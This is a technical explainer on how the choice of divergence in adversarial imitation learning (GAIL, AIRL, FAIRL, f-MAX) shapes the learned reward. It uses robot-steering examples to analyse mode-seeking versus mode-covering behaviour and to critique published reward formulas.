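# How the choice of divergence in imitation learning shapes the learned reward and its exploitation

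## What does it mean to imitate by matching distributions?

In imitation learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. In plain reinforcement learning, a designer instead writes down a reward (a number for every step), and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. Good rewards are hard to write for many tasks, while demonstrations are often easy to get. One large family of methods combines the two approaches by comparing the agent's behaviour with the expert's, turning the difference into a reward, and training the agent on that reward. Statistics offers many ways to measure the difference between two distributions, and the choice among them determines both the reward and how an agent can collect it without doing the task.

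### A robot and an obstacle

As an example, a robot starts in front of an obstacle and has to reach a goal behind it. At the start, it can steer left into the left lane, steer right into the right lane, or drive straight and collide. From either lane, one move forward takes it to the goal, where it stays. The expert steers left in half of its runs and right in the other half.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. This sum usually weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps ahead adds 0.81 to the return.

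The occupancy measure applies the same weights to visits. For a policy π it is

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to one, as in the definition that Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) give in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. For the expert above it comes to 0.05 for each of the two steering choices, 0.045 for driving forward in each lane, and 0.81 for staying parked at the goal.

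The expected return of a policy is its average reward under this distribution, divided by 1 − γ. So two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return on every reward that depends on states and actions, including the one that the expert had in mind and nobody wrote down. The occupancy measure also determines the policy: divide the value for an action by the total for its state. Steering left gets 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.05), or one half. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build on this one-to-one link. (In states that a policy never reaches the total is zero and the division leaves the action open, which does no harm as long as the policy stays away from them.)

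### Copying actions, and how the errors compound

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. It needs no reward and no practice in the environment. Its weakness is that the training loss covers only the expert's states, but the robot's own actions can lead it to other states.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this makes errors compound, with a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Their follow-up with Gordon, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), states that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. Errors compound because one wrong action may put the robot somewhere the expert never was, where the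 training data don't show how to get back. If the robot leaves the track with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps and never recovers, it spends about 4.9 steps off the track on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake lasted one step.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) later found that even an algorithm that can query the expert during training cannot beat cloning in the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid any dependence on the task's length. They assume that the policy class contains the expert and is not too complex, and that the total reward of an episode stays within a fixed range.

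With continuous actions the worst case is much harsher. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator's execution error can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. Their proof uses two candidate systems that fit the data equally well, and an action rule close enough to the expert's to imitate it will destabilise one of them. The result covers every algorithm that learns from recordings alone, including inverse reinforcement learning, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses it to justify changing how robots execute actions and how experts collect data. The result concerns hard cases, however. Foster and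 colleagues tested a simulated walker with continuous actions and found that the normalised error did not grow with the length of the task.

### The adversarial loop

Matching the whole occupancy measure brings the robot's own states into the objective. A robot that drifts off the track produces state-action pairs that the expert never produced, and these count as mismatch. The difficulty is that nobody can compute ρ_π without knowing how the environment works, so the program has to sample it by running the policy. Adversarial imitation learning does this in a loop:

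1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Train a discriminator D, a classifier that estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert.
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward for each pair the policy visited, by a fixed formula, the reward assignment function.
4. Improve the policy on these rewards with a step of reinforcement learning, and go back to step 1.

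The discriminator in effect estimates the density ratio u, the expert's occupancy of a state-action pair divided by the policy's. With equal numbers of examples from both sides, the best possible discriminator outputs D = u/(1 + u), so log u can be computed directly from D. Suppose the robot currently always steers left. Its occupancy of that choice is 0.1 and the expert's is 0.05, so u is 1/2 and D is 1/3. At the goal the two occupancies are equal, so u is 1 and D is 1/2. Steering right appears only among the expert's examples, so D is close to 1 there, and a reward that rises with D is highest for that action. The robot collects that reward only if it sometimes tries steering right. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that their method has to explore at random to find the actions that bring it closer to the expert.

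Ho and Ermon introduced the loop under the name GAIL. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older approach, first infers a cost function that makes the expert look optimal and then trains a policy on it, often with a full reinforcement learning run inside every update. They proved that the two stages together amount to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, in a sense that depends only on how one regularises the cost function. One choice of regulariser gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and with it the discriminator. (Their D is the probability that a pair came from the policy, the reverse of the convention used here, and their divergence is twice the one defined below.)

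"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance for every amount of data tried. On the hardest, a three-dimensional humanoid, it matched the expert exactly, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the environment as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward.

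*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presents AIRL, which keeps the adversarial loop but tries to learn a reward that remains useful after training. Its discriminator D has the form exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f is the sum of a learned reward g(s) and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s), with s the current state and s′ the next. Such a shaping term never changes which policy is best in the training environment, but it can mislead an agent once the environment changes, so AIRL separates it from g. In deterministic environments where the true reward depends only on the state, and under a condition on how states connect, g recovers that reward up to an additive constant. The constant matters when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals log u when the discriminator is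 optimal. In the paper's tests, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL at imitation and far better when the learned reward had to carry over to a changed environment.

### Six measures of mismatch

The table defines the measures compared below. Sums run over all state-action pairs, logarithms are natural, and the last column gives each measure's value for the robot that always steers left.

| Measure | In words | Formula | Always left |
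|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Average log of expert's occupancy over policy's, taken over what the expert does | Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E / ρ_π) | infinite |
| Reverse KL | Average log of policy's occupancy over expert's, taken over what the policy does | Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π / ρ_E) | 0.13 |
| Jensen–Shannon | Average KL divergence of the two from their equal mixture m | ½ Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E / m) + ½ Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π / m) | 0.041 |
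| Total variation | Share of the probability mass that is in the wrong place | Σ max(ρ_E − ρ_π, 0) | 0.095 |
| Chi-squared | Average squared distance of u from 1, taken over what the policy does | Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)² / ρ_π | infinite |
| Wasserstein-1 | Least total of mass times distance when moving one distribution onto the other | min over transport plans M of Σ M(x, y) d(x, y) | 0.285 |

The Wasserstein value assumes that each left-hand pair lies three metres from its right-hand counterpart. If the lanes were thirty metres apart, it would rise to 2.85. The other five values would not change, because those measures compare expert and policy at each pair separately and don't use the distance between pairs. All five are f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the density ratio over the policy's occupancy, with f(1) = 0. The function u log u gives forward KL, and −log u gives reverse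 KL. Some f-divergences change when expert and policy are swapped. In this example, the swap changes the chi-squared value from infinity to 0.19.

Behavioural cloning also minimises a divergence between distributions. Forward KL between occupancy measures is the sum of the mismatch between the states visited and the mismatch between actions in the expert's states. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that cloning minimises only the second term. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that cloning minimises forward KL between whole trajectories, and that a divergence between trajectories is never smaller than the same divergence between average state-action distributions. Over T undiscounted steps, forward KL between trajectories is T times the average cloning loss,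 because the environment's probabilities cancel. The occupancy mismatch is therefore at most T times the average cloning loss.

Matching the expert's states, which cloning leaves out, appears to matter a good deal in practice. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared cloning with AIRL, which they showed to minimise reverse KL, and with a forward-KL version of AIRL. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and the forward-KL version 7,924. Both adversarial methods also outscored cloning on the other three tasks and with more demonstrations. The direction of the KL divergence cannot explain the gap, since the forward-KL version uses the same direction as cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute the gap to state matching. This is plausible, but the adversarial methods also practised in the environment and cloning did not, so the comparison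 does not separate the two effects.

### One minimum, and a reward that moves

All six measures are zero when the policy's occupancy measure equals the expert's and positive otherwise. For the f-divergences, this follows from convexity, since the average of f(u) is at least f of the average of u, which is f(1) = 0. For the five in the table, equality requires u = 1 everywhere. For Wasserstein-1, it holds as long as the distance between any two different pairs is positive. So if the policy class contains the expert, the data are unlimited and the optimisation is perfect, all six measures and the cloning loss lead to the same policy. (An entropy bonus, which GAIL's objective allows, can shift the minimum; Ho and Ermon set it to zero in all but one task.) The choice of divergence affects the final policy only when one of these three conditions fails.

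In practice, all of these conditions tend to fail. Ke and colleagues describe a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and a learner whose steering must follow a single bell curve of fixed width. No setting of that learner brings any of the divergences to zero, and the best setting depends on which divergence is used. A finite set of demonstrations also leaves most state-action pairs in a large environment with an expert count of zero. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching would then forbid the policy from visiting any of those pairs, only because the data is limited. The discriminator, in turn, is a neural network that takes a few gradient steps between policy updates, so the reward at any moment reflects a partly outdated estimate of u.

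Exploiting a fixed reward means finding behaviour that scores well but that the designer did not intend. This idea is harder to apply in the adversarial loop, where the reward changes with the policy. If the robot always steers left, the reward for steering left falls. The robot may then switch to always steering right, and the reward reverses. At a perfect match, D is one half everywhere and the reward is the same for every action, which is why Fu and colleagues consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a lasting reward. A high score in one round is therefore weak evidence of either good imitation or exploitation.

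If the robot finds a blind spot in the discriminator and the next discriminator closes it, training is working normally. The policy is degenerate in a more serious way if behaviour absent from the demonstrations still keeps its learned reward high, or its divergence low, after the discriminator has trained on that behaviour. This can happen because the divergence gives the behaviour little weight, because the reward formula adds or subtracts a reward at every step regardless of what the agent does, or because the discriminator cannot distinguish the behaviour from the expert's. If the discriminator is instead frozen and a fresh policy is trained on it, the reward is fixed and the old meaning of exploitation applies. In either case, detecting the problem requires a measure other than the learned reward. Chirra and colleagues, for example, score a reward formula by the Wasserstein distance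 between the trained policy's runs and the expert's demonstrations.

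## How does each divergence become a reward?

In the third step of the adversarial loop, a formula turns the discriminator's estimate of the density ratio u into a reward. The formula must ensure that the divergence falls when the agent changes its behaviour to collect more reward. For every f-divergence, a one-line derivation gives such a formula, and most rewards in use follow it. The best-known reward for forward KL does not, and when the agent nearly matches the expert, it rewards the agent for moving away.

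### A reward that stays fixed while the policy moves

An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the pairs the policy visits, so giving the agent a reward of −f(u) for each pair makes its average reward exactly minus the divergence. This equality isn't enough, because u depends on the policy, whereas a reinforcement learning step treats each pair's reward as a fixed number and moves the policy towards pairs with higher rewards. With the discriminator held fixed, a small change in the policy must also raise the average reward by as much as it lowers the divergence.

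Suppose that a small change in the policy adds δ(s, a) to the occupancy of each pair. A pair's term in the divergence is ρ_π f(ρ_E / ρ_π), and the derivative of this term with respect to ρ_π is f(u) − u f′(u), where f′ is the slope of f. The divergence thus changes by Σ δ (f(u) − u f′(u)), and the average of a fixed reward r changes by Σ δ r. The two changes are equal and opposite if

r(u) = u f′(u) − f(u).

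*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) derives the same expression with the opposite sign, for a method that adjusts a reward network until the agent's states match the expert's. *f-Policy Gradients* (2023) trains agents to reach goals. It puts the two distributions in the opposite order and weights the policy gradient by f′ of the ratio of the policy's density to the target's. In terms of u, that weight is also −r(u).

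Differentiating r gives a slope of u f″(u). Since f is convex, f″ is never negative, so the reward never falls as u rises. The agent therefore never gets a lower reward at a pair because the expert visits it more often. A proposed reward that falls anywhere as u rises cannot be the r(u) of an f-divergence.

The slope at u = 1 is f″(1), so all smooth f-divergences give nearly the same reward close to a match, apart from scale and an additive constant. They differ in how they treat large mismatches, so differences in how an agent can exploit them are most likely to appear there.

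The constant is arbitrary. As long as the policy visits everything the expert visits, u averages to 1 over the policy's data, so adding c(u − 1) to f leaves the divergence unchanged and adds c to the reward at every step. Ghasemipour and colleagues assume in their derivation that all episodes have the same length, or that they end with a fixed probability at each step. Under either assumption the constant has no effect, but it may strongly affect an agent that can end its episodes early.

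### The variational form and f-MAX

Adversarial methods arrive at the same reward from another direction. Define the convex conjugate of f as f*(t), the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. Then for any function T of state-action pairs,

D_f(expert || policy) ≥ E_expert[T] − E_policy[f*(T)],

where the two terms on the right are averages over the expert's and the policy's data. This is the variational form of the divergence. It is useful because a program can estimate both averages from samples without knowing either density. Each pair contributes ρ_E T − ρ_π f*(T) to the right-hand side. That contribution is largest at T = f′(u), and if T has this value everywhere, the bound becomes an equality.

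Ghasemipour and colleagues built their procedure, f-MAX, on this form. It alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the policy fixed and train T to maximise the right-hand side.
2. Hold T fixed and train the policy to collect as much f*(T) as possible.

The expert's average does not depend on the policy, so the second step can lower the bound only by raising the policy's average of f*(T). With an optimal T, the reward is f*(f′(u)) = u f′(u) − f(u), the formula above. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, justify the second step with the policy gradient theorem, which lets the agent treat f*(T) as an ordinary reward and maximise its sum over an episode.

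Most implementations train an ordinary classifier D, compute u as D/(1 − D), and substitute u into the reward formula instead of training T. When the classifier is optimal, both methods give the same reward.

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) stresses that the guarantee covers only small steps. If the robot in front of the obstacle now steers left in 80% of its runs, while its expert does so in half, then u is 0.625 for everything on the left, 2.5 for everything on the right and 1 at the goal. The reverse-KL reward, log u − 1, is −1.47 on the left and −0.08 on the right. A small shift to the right is correct, but an agent that fully optimised this reward would always steer right, and its reverse KL would rise from 0.037 to 0.13.

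Arenz and Neumann penalise the agent for moving away from its previous policy. Their reward is log u plus the action's log-probability under the old policy, minus its log-probability under the new one. They prove that, with an optimal discriminator, any policy that scores higher on this objective than the old one also has a lower reverse KL, however large the step. In the robot's case, full optimisation takes it from going left 80% of the time to 22%, and the divergence falls only slightly, from 0.037 to 0.031. Repeating the step brings the robot to 50% with smaller and smaller swings.

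This result also bears on a dispute about AIRL. Ghasemipour and colleagues derive AIRL as f-MAX with reverse KL. Ni and colleagues object that the derivation assumes a plain classifier, while the original AIRL builds the policy's action probabilities into the discriminator. When that discriminator is optimal, its learned part equals log u + log π(a|s), which changes whenever the policy does. It therefore can't be the lasting reward that AIRL is meant to recover, and Ni and colleagues conclude that AIRL does not minimise reverse KL between occupancy measures. However, log u + log π(a|s), computed for the old policy, is the fixed part of Arenz and Neumann's reward, and they show that AIRL is an instance of their method. Ni and colleagues seem right that AIRL's learned part is not a lasting reward, but less convincing about the direction in which the policy moves.

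### What each reward pays for

The table applies the formula to the five f-divergences defined earlier. It uses twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Ho and Ermon do; the factor of two only rescales the reward. The last five columns give the reward at five values of u, from a pair that the policy visits ten times as often as the expert does (u = 0.1) to one that it visits a tenth as often (u = 10).

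| Divergence | f(u) | Reward r(u) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | u | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Reverse KL | −log u | log u − 1 | −3.30 | −1.69 | −1.00 | −0.31 | 1.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon, doubled | u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2) | log(1 + u) − log 2 | −0.60 | −0.29 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.70 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | u² − 1 | −0.99 | −0.75 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 99.00 |
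| Total variation | max(u − 1, 0) | 0 below u = 1, 1 above | 0 | 0 | jump | 1 | 1 |

When episodes have a fixed length, only the differences along a row affect the agent. Under forward KL, the large differences are on the right. Moving from a pair with u = 2 to one with u = 10 raises the agent's reward by 8, while moving from u = 0.1 to a pair the expert never visits lowers it by only 0.1. The agent therefore has a strong reason to take up expert behaviour it neglects, but little reason to give up behaviour the expert never shows. Chi-squared has the same pattern in a stronger form.

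Under reverse KL, by contrast, the reward is log u, which falls without limit as u approaches zero. A single step where the expert never goes can therefore outweigh many good ones, while raising u from 2 to 10 adds only 1.6 to the reward. In practice the penalty is limited because programs cap the discriminator's output. Ghasemipour and colleagues, for example, clip log u to between −10 and 10.

The Jensen–Shannon reward behaves like forward KL at the low end and like reverse KL at the high end. It never drops below −0.69, so once the agent is far from the expert's behaviour, moving further away barely lowers the reward. For expert behaviour that the agent neglects, the reward grows only logarithmically. Total variation gives the crudest reward of the five, since it shows only whether the agent visits a pair too often or too rarely, not by how much.

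The agent only receives these rewards for pairs that it tries. This is a serious problem under forward KL, because the pairs with the largest rewards are by definition the ones that the policy seldom visits. The variance of the reward u over the policy's data equals the chi-squared divergence, which grows without bound as the policy stops visiting pairs that the expert visits. Most samples then have a small reward and a few have an enormous one, which makes the estimated gradient very noisy.

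### The formulas in use, and what papers call them

Three reward formulas recur in published code. Each is written in terms of D, which equals u/(1 + u) at its optimum, so each is a function of u there. The fourth row of the table gives the forward KL reward that Ghasemipour and colleagues introduced, where x is log u.

| Reward | In terms of u | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | f-divergence with this reward |
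|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + u) | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 2.40 | Jensen–Shannon |
| log D − log(1 − D) | log u | −2.30 | −0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Reverse KL |
| log D | log u − log(1 + u) | −2.40 | −1.10 | −0.69 | −0.41 | −0.10 | KL(mixture \|\| expert) |
| −x exp(x) | −u log u | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.00 | −1.39 | −23.03 | None |

The first two rows match rewards derived above, apart from the constant. The third belongs to a divergence not yet discussed, which Chirra and colleagues list as "unnamed". It does have a name in work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), the image-generating systems from which imitation learning took the adversarial loop. GAN generators are often trained to raise log D, which is called non-saturating training. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) shows that this approximately minimises the KL divergence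 from the equal mixture of data and model to the data. The paper calls this divergence softened reverse KL and finds it qualitatively similar to reverse KL. The generator function for twice this divergence is (1 + u) log((1 + u)/(2u)). Putting it into the reward formula gives log D plus a constant, so log D corresponds to softened reverse KL in imitation learning too.

Papers use the name "GAIL" for different rewards. Ho and Ermon's agent minimizes log D, with D defined the other way round. In the convention used here, its reward is −log(1 − D), the Jensen–Shannon reward in the first row. Chirra and colleagues call this reward "GAIL" and the log D reward "GAIL-heuristic". Ghasemipour and colleagues, however, give log D as GAIL's reward and associate it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) also lists log D under GAIL.

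The rewards log D and −log(1 − D) mirror each other. log D rises by 1.30 from u = 0.1 to u = 0.5, but by only 0.31 from u = 2 to u = 10. −log(1 − D) rises by 0.31 over the first range and 1.30 over the second. This explains why the papers describe GAIL in opposite terms, each consistent with the formula it uses. Ghasemipour and colleagues say GAIL only discourages the policy from going somewhere more often than the expert does, whereas Chirra and colleagues say it only encourages the policy to catch up where the expert goes more often.

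*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* uses a third reward, log D − log(1 − D), for its versions of both GAIL and AIRL, so its GAIL trains on the reverse-KL reward. The paper uses this formula because one of the other two is always positive and the other always negative, which can lead an agent to prolong its episodes or cut them short. To know which divergence a "GAIL" result concerns, a reader has to check both the reward formula and what D stands for. Getting the meaning of D wrong is worse than picking the wrong divergence. If D is the probability that a pair came from the policy, a reward of log D increases as the agent becomes easier for the discriminator to recognise.

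### FAIRL's reward for forward KL

The last row of the table gives the reward of FAIRL, Ghasemipour and colleagues' forward-KL version of AIRL. They introduced it because they believed f-MAX fails for forward KL. In Appendix E of their paper, they start from the f-MAX reward for forward KL, which is u. The average of u over the policy's data is Σ ρ_π (ρ_E / ρ_π), which equals 1 whatever the policy does. They conclude that the policy gets no signal to train on.

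The average is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because it relies on u changing with the policy, whereas the reward stays fixed during a policy update. The robot that steers left in 80% of its runs earns 0.625 per step on the left, 2.5 on the right and 1 at the goal, for an average of 1. If it shifts to 70% left under these same rewards, its average rises to 1.036 and the forward KL falls from 0.042 to 0.017. For very small shifts, the rise and the fall are equal. The reward therefore gives the policy a signal in the right direction.

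Experiments with *f-IRL* support this. With forward KL, Ni and colleagues' method relies on the same quantity u, and with a single demonstration it reached 82% to 94% of the expert's return on four simulated locomotion tasks. Unlike f-MAX, it uses u to train a reward network and then trains a policy on that network. Ni and colleagues also found that their gradient gave little guidance while the agent was far from the expert, so they mixed expert trajectories into the estimate. The practical difficulty with forward KL therefore seems to be too little overlap between the agent's data and the expert's, rather than a missing signal.

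To replace u, Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed −x exp(x), which equals −u log u. Appendix F correctly shows that the average of this reward over the policy's data is exactly minus the forward KL, up to a factor for episode length. But −u log u is −f(u), which the first derivation had to reject. Its average is correct when each policy is paired with its own discriminator, which doesn't guarantee that its gradient is correct while the discriminator is held fixed.

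The reward −u log u fails the slope test because its slope, −log u − 1, is positive only while u is below 1/e, or about 0.37. The reward peaks at that point, where its value is also 1/e. Beyond it, the agent earns less at a pair the more the expert favours that pair. The robot at 80% left earns 0.29 per step on the left, where it already goes too often, and −2.29 on the right, where it goes too rarely. Its average reward is −0.042, which is exactly the negative of the forward KL, consistent with Appendix F. But if the reward stays fixed while the robot shifts to 90% left, its average reward rises to 0.007, even though the forward KL more than doubles to 0.097.

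With an optimal discriminator, this continues at every later step. The lane the robot uses more than half the time gets a positive reward and the other gets a negative one, so the robot drifts towards always using one lane. An even split would match the expert, but any small deviation from it grows.

The same thing happens near any match. When u = 1 + ε for a small ε, the correct forward-KL reward is 1 + ε and FAIRL's is approximately −ε. So, to first order, FAIRL's update near a match increases the divergence it is supposed to reduce.

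Many different rewards have the same average, so we can infer little about the gradient from it. Since u averages to 1, the reward −u log u + 10(u − 1) also averages to minus the forward KL. At u = 1 it rises with a slope of 9, while FAIRL's reward falls with a slope of −1. Appendix F would justify either reward equally well. The formula u f′(u) − f(u) does not have this problem, because adding a multiple of u − 1 to f changes the resulting reward only by a constant.

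### Why FAIRL may work anyway

Ghasemipour and colleagues plot their reward and describe its unusual shape. The agent gets the most reward where it goes slightly more often than the expert, loses little where it goes far more often, and receives a severe penalty where it goes less often. They think this makes the policy cover the expert's distribution "outwards to inwards", starting where the expert seldom goes and moving gradually towards its most common behaviour. Chirra and colleagues repeat their description of the shape, and Ni and colleagues accept that FAIRL minimises forward KL, although Ni and colleagues' own table of gradients implies a reward that rises with u.

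This reading holds only in part, as a simple case shows. Suppose the expert chooses points on a line from a bell curve of width 1, and the policy uses a bell curve with the same centre but a width of 10. FAIRL's reward then peaks 2.6 units from the centre on either side, so the agent gains by moving in from further out, as the reading suggests. When the policy narrows to a width of 2, the peaks move in to 2.1 units. But at a width of 1.2 they are back out at 2.8, and they keep moving outward without limit as the policy approaches the expert. The centre, where the expert is most often found, is penalised throughout. If the policy can change only its width, this penalty outweighs the reward at the peaks, so at every width above 1 the fixed reward makes the policy wider.

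FAIRL nevertheless scored about as well as AIRL on simulated robots, possibly because the agents rarely reached the range in which the reward falls. FAIRL's reward rises with u, as it should, until u = 1/e, where the discriminator gives the agent's behaviour a 27% chance of coming from the expert. With few demonstrations and many dimensions, a neural network can often distinguish the two well enough to keep this probability below 27%, even when the agent performs the task well.

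The tuning in the paper fits this explanation, though it doesn't prove it. Both methods used a gradient penalty, which smooths the discriminator's output and so makes it less confident. After first trials on HalfCheetah, Ghasemipour and colleagues searched penalty weights between 2 and 16 for AIRL, and between 0.01 and 0.5 for FAIRL. A weaker penalty allows a more confident discriminator, which keeps more of the agent's behaviour below the turning point. They also report that good settings were harder to find for FAIRL, and they suspect the shape of its reward is the reason. With log u clipped at 10, FAIRL's reward can range from 0.37 down to about −220,000, while AIRL's stays between −10 and 10.

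FAIRL's scores are therefore weak evidence about forward KL. They also do not settle whether the direction of the KL divergence helps explain the gap between cloning and the adversarial methods. They could rule that out only if FAIRL descended the forward KL, and with an optimal discriminator it does not do so when the policy is close to matching the expert. Training the policy on u itself would be a cleaner test.

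## When does an agent copy one expert behaviour, and when does it blend several?

The choice of divergence matters most when the policy cannot reproduce the expert. The standard example is an expert who does the same task in two ways, which gives the distribution of expert behaviour two peaks, or modes. A mode-seeking policy settles on one of them, while a mode-covering policy spreads over both and may also include behaviours in between.

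### Two lanes and a single bell curve

Suppose a robot chooses a single steering value, and there is an obstacle at 0. The experts steer to −3 half the time and to +3 the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each. The policy is a single Gaussian (a bell curve), so training can adjust only its centre and width. Arenz and Neumann note that policies in imitation learning often have this form.

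Forward KL is lowest when the Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the experts' steering. The mean is 0 and the variance is 3² + 0.5² = 9.25, so the standard deviation is about 3.04. This policy puts about 26% of its actions within 1 of the obstacle, where the experts put about one in 30,000. If the width stays fixed at 0.5, the best centre is still 0, and 95% of the actions fall within 1 of the obstacle. Ordinary regression has the same flaw. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) explains that a squared-error loss leads to the average of the valid actions, which usually isn't a valid action itself.

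Reverse KL is lowest for a Gaussian that copies only one lane. In that lane, the policy's density is twice the experts', so its reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69. The forward-KL solution has a reverse KL of 5.76, because at the obstacle its density is about ten million times the experts'. Minimising reverse KL can still leave the policy in the less common lane. If the experts went left in 80% of their runs, reverse KL would be 0.22 for a policy that goes left and 1.61 for one that goes right, but both would be local minima, so a policy that starts on the right may stay there.

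The table compares the two solutions for these experts and for less precise ones, whose standard deviation around each lane is 1. The blend always has the experts' overall mean and variance.

| Divergence | Spread 0.5: one lane | Spread 0.5: blend | Spread 1: one lane | Spread 1: blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 35.3 | 1.11 | 8.31 | 0.46 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | 5.76 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.216 | 0.297 | 0.214 | 0.128 |

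Each KL divergence ranks the two solutions the same way whether or not the experts are precise, but the Jensen–Shannon ranking reverses. Jensen–Shannon is lower for one lane when the experts are precise and lower for the blend when they are not, even though the blend still puts 25% of its actions within a distance of 1 from the obstacle. Its value for one lane is about the same in both cases, because the policy always leaves out half of the experts' behaviour. Its value for the blend falls when the experts are less precise, because wider lanes overlap more with the blend's wide bell curve.

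The Wasserstein distances are simplest to work out if the experts are treated as two points, at −3 and +3. If the policy always steers to the same value x between them, half of its mass has to move x + 3 and the other half 3 − x, so Wasserstein-1 is 3 whether the policy passes the obstacle or hits it. The square of Wasserstein-2 is the least average squared distance, which is 9 at the obstacle and 18 in either lane, so Wasserstein-2 is lower for the crash. If the policy is a Gaussian whose width can also vary, both distances are lowest when it is centred on the obstacle, with a standard deviation of 2.55 for Wasserstein-1 and 2.39 for Wasserstein-2. About 31% and 32% of its actions, respectively, then land within 1 of the obstacle, slightly more than under forward KL. Both distances depend only on steering values, so the middle is a low-distance compromise between the lanes even though the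 obstacle is there.

### The experiments behind the case for reverse KL

In 2019, Ke and colleagues argued for reverse KL because they considered it safer. If a policy cannot match the expert, they would rather it always turned left around a tree, as some demonstrators did, than sometimes hit the tree. They ran tests in two small environments where they could enumerate every policy and compute each divergence exactly.

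The simpler environment has one state and three actions, a, b and c. The expert chooses a and b equally often and never chooses c. The learner can either always choose a, always choose b, or use a mixed policy that picks a and b with probability 0.28 each and c with probability 0.44. Reverse KL was lowest for the policies that always choose one action, while forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were lowest for the mixed policy. The other environment is a nine-cell grid with an undesirable cell in the centre, which the expert passes sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. Minimising reverse KL again produced one of the expert's routes, while minimising either of the other two divergences produced a policy that interpolates between the routes.

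For Jensen–Shannon, the result with three actions depends heavily on the mixed policy choosing a and b with probability 0.28 each. The divergence is then 0.184 for the mixed policy and 0.216 for a single action. Jensen–Shannon is symmetric, so it penalises leaving out half of the expert's behaviour exactly as much as spending half the time on something the expert never does. The two options would therefore tie at 0.216 if the mixed policy chose a and b with probability 0.25 each and c half the time. Below 0.25, the single action has the lower divergence. Ke and colleagues varied this probability too, and found that Jensen–Shannon fell between the two KL divergences. Their default of 0.28 is only just above the threshold, so the example shows that Jensen–Shannon can blend but is weak evidence that it usually does.

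Ke and colleagues then trained policies by gradient steps against a learned discriminator, and only the reverse-KL version settled on one expert behaviour. Their last experiment, on simulated robots, could not test what happens with several behaviours because the expert was a trained policy with only one. Both the reverse-KL and Jensen–Shannon algorithms also kept getting stuck there until the true reward was mixed in with a weight of 0.2. Reverse KL then ended higher than Jensen–Shannon on three tasks and about level on the other three. The evidence for reverse KL on tasks with several behaviours therefore comes from the two small environments.

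### Is Jensen–Shannon mode-covering or mode-seeking?

In their introduction, Ke and colleagues group Jensen–Shannon with forward KL as divergences that cover modes and end up interpolating between them. Ghasemipour and colleagues, writing in the same year, group GAIL with AIRL as methods whose divergences are more mode-seeking than that of behavioural cloning. Both papers describe GAIL as minimising Jensen–Shannon, so they seem to contradict each other.

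The papers disagree partly because they compare Jensen–Shannon with different divergences. It is more mode-seeking than forward KL and less so than reverse KL, so how a paper describes it depends on which of the two it is compared with. Ke and colleagues say later in their paper that it can behave either way, depending on the environment, the demonstrations and where the optimisation starts. The table above supports this weaker claim, since changing only the experts' precision changed the answer.

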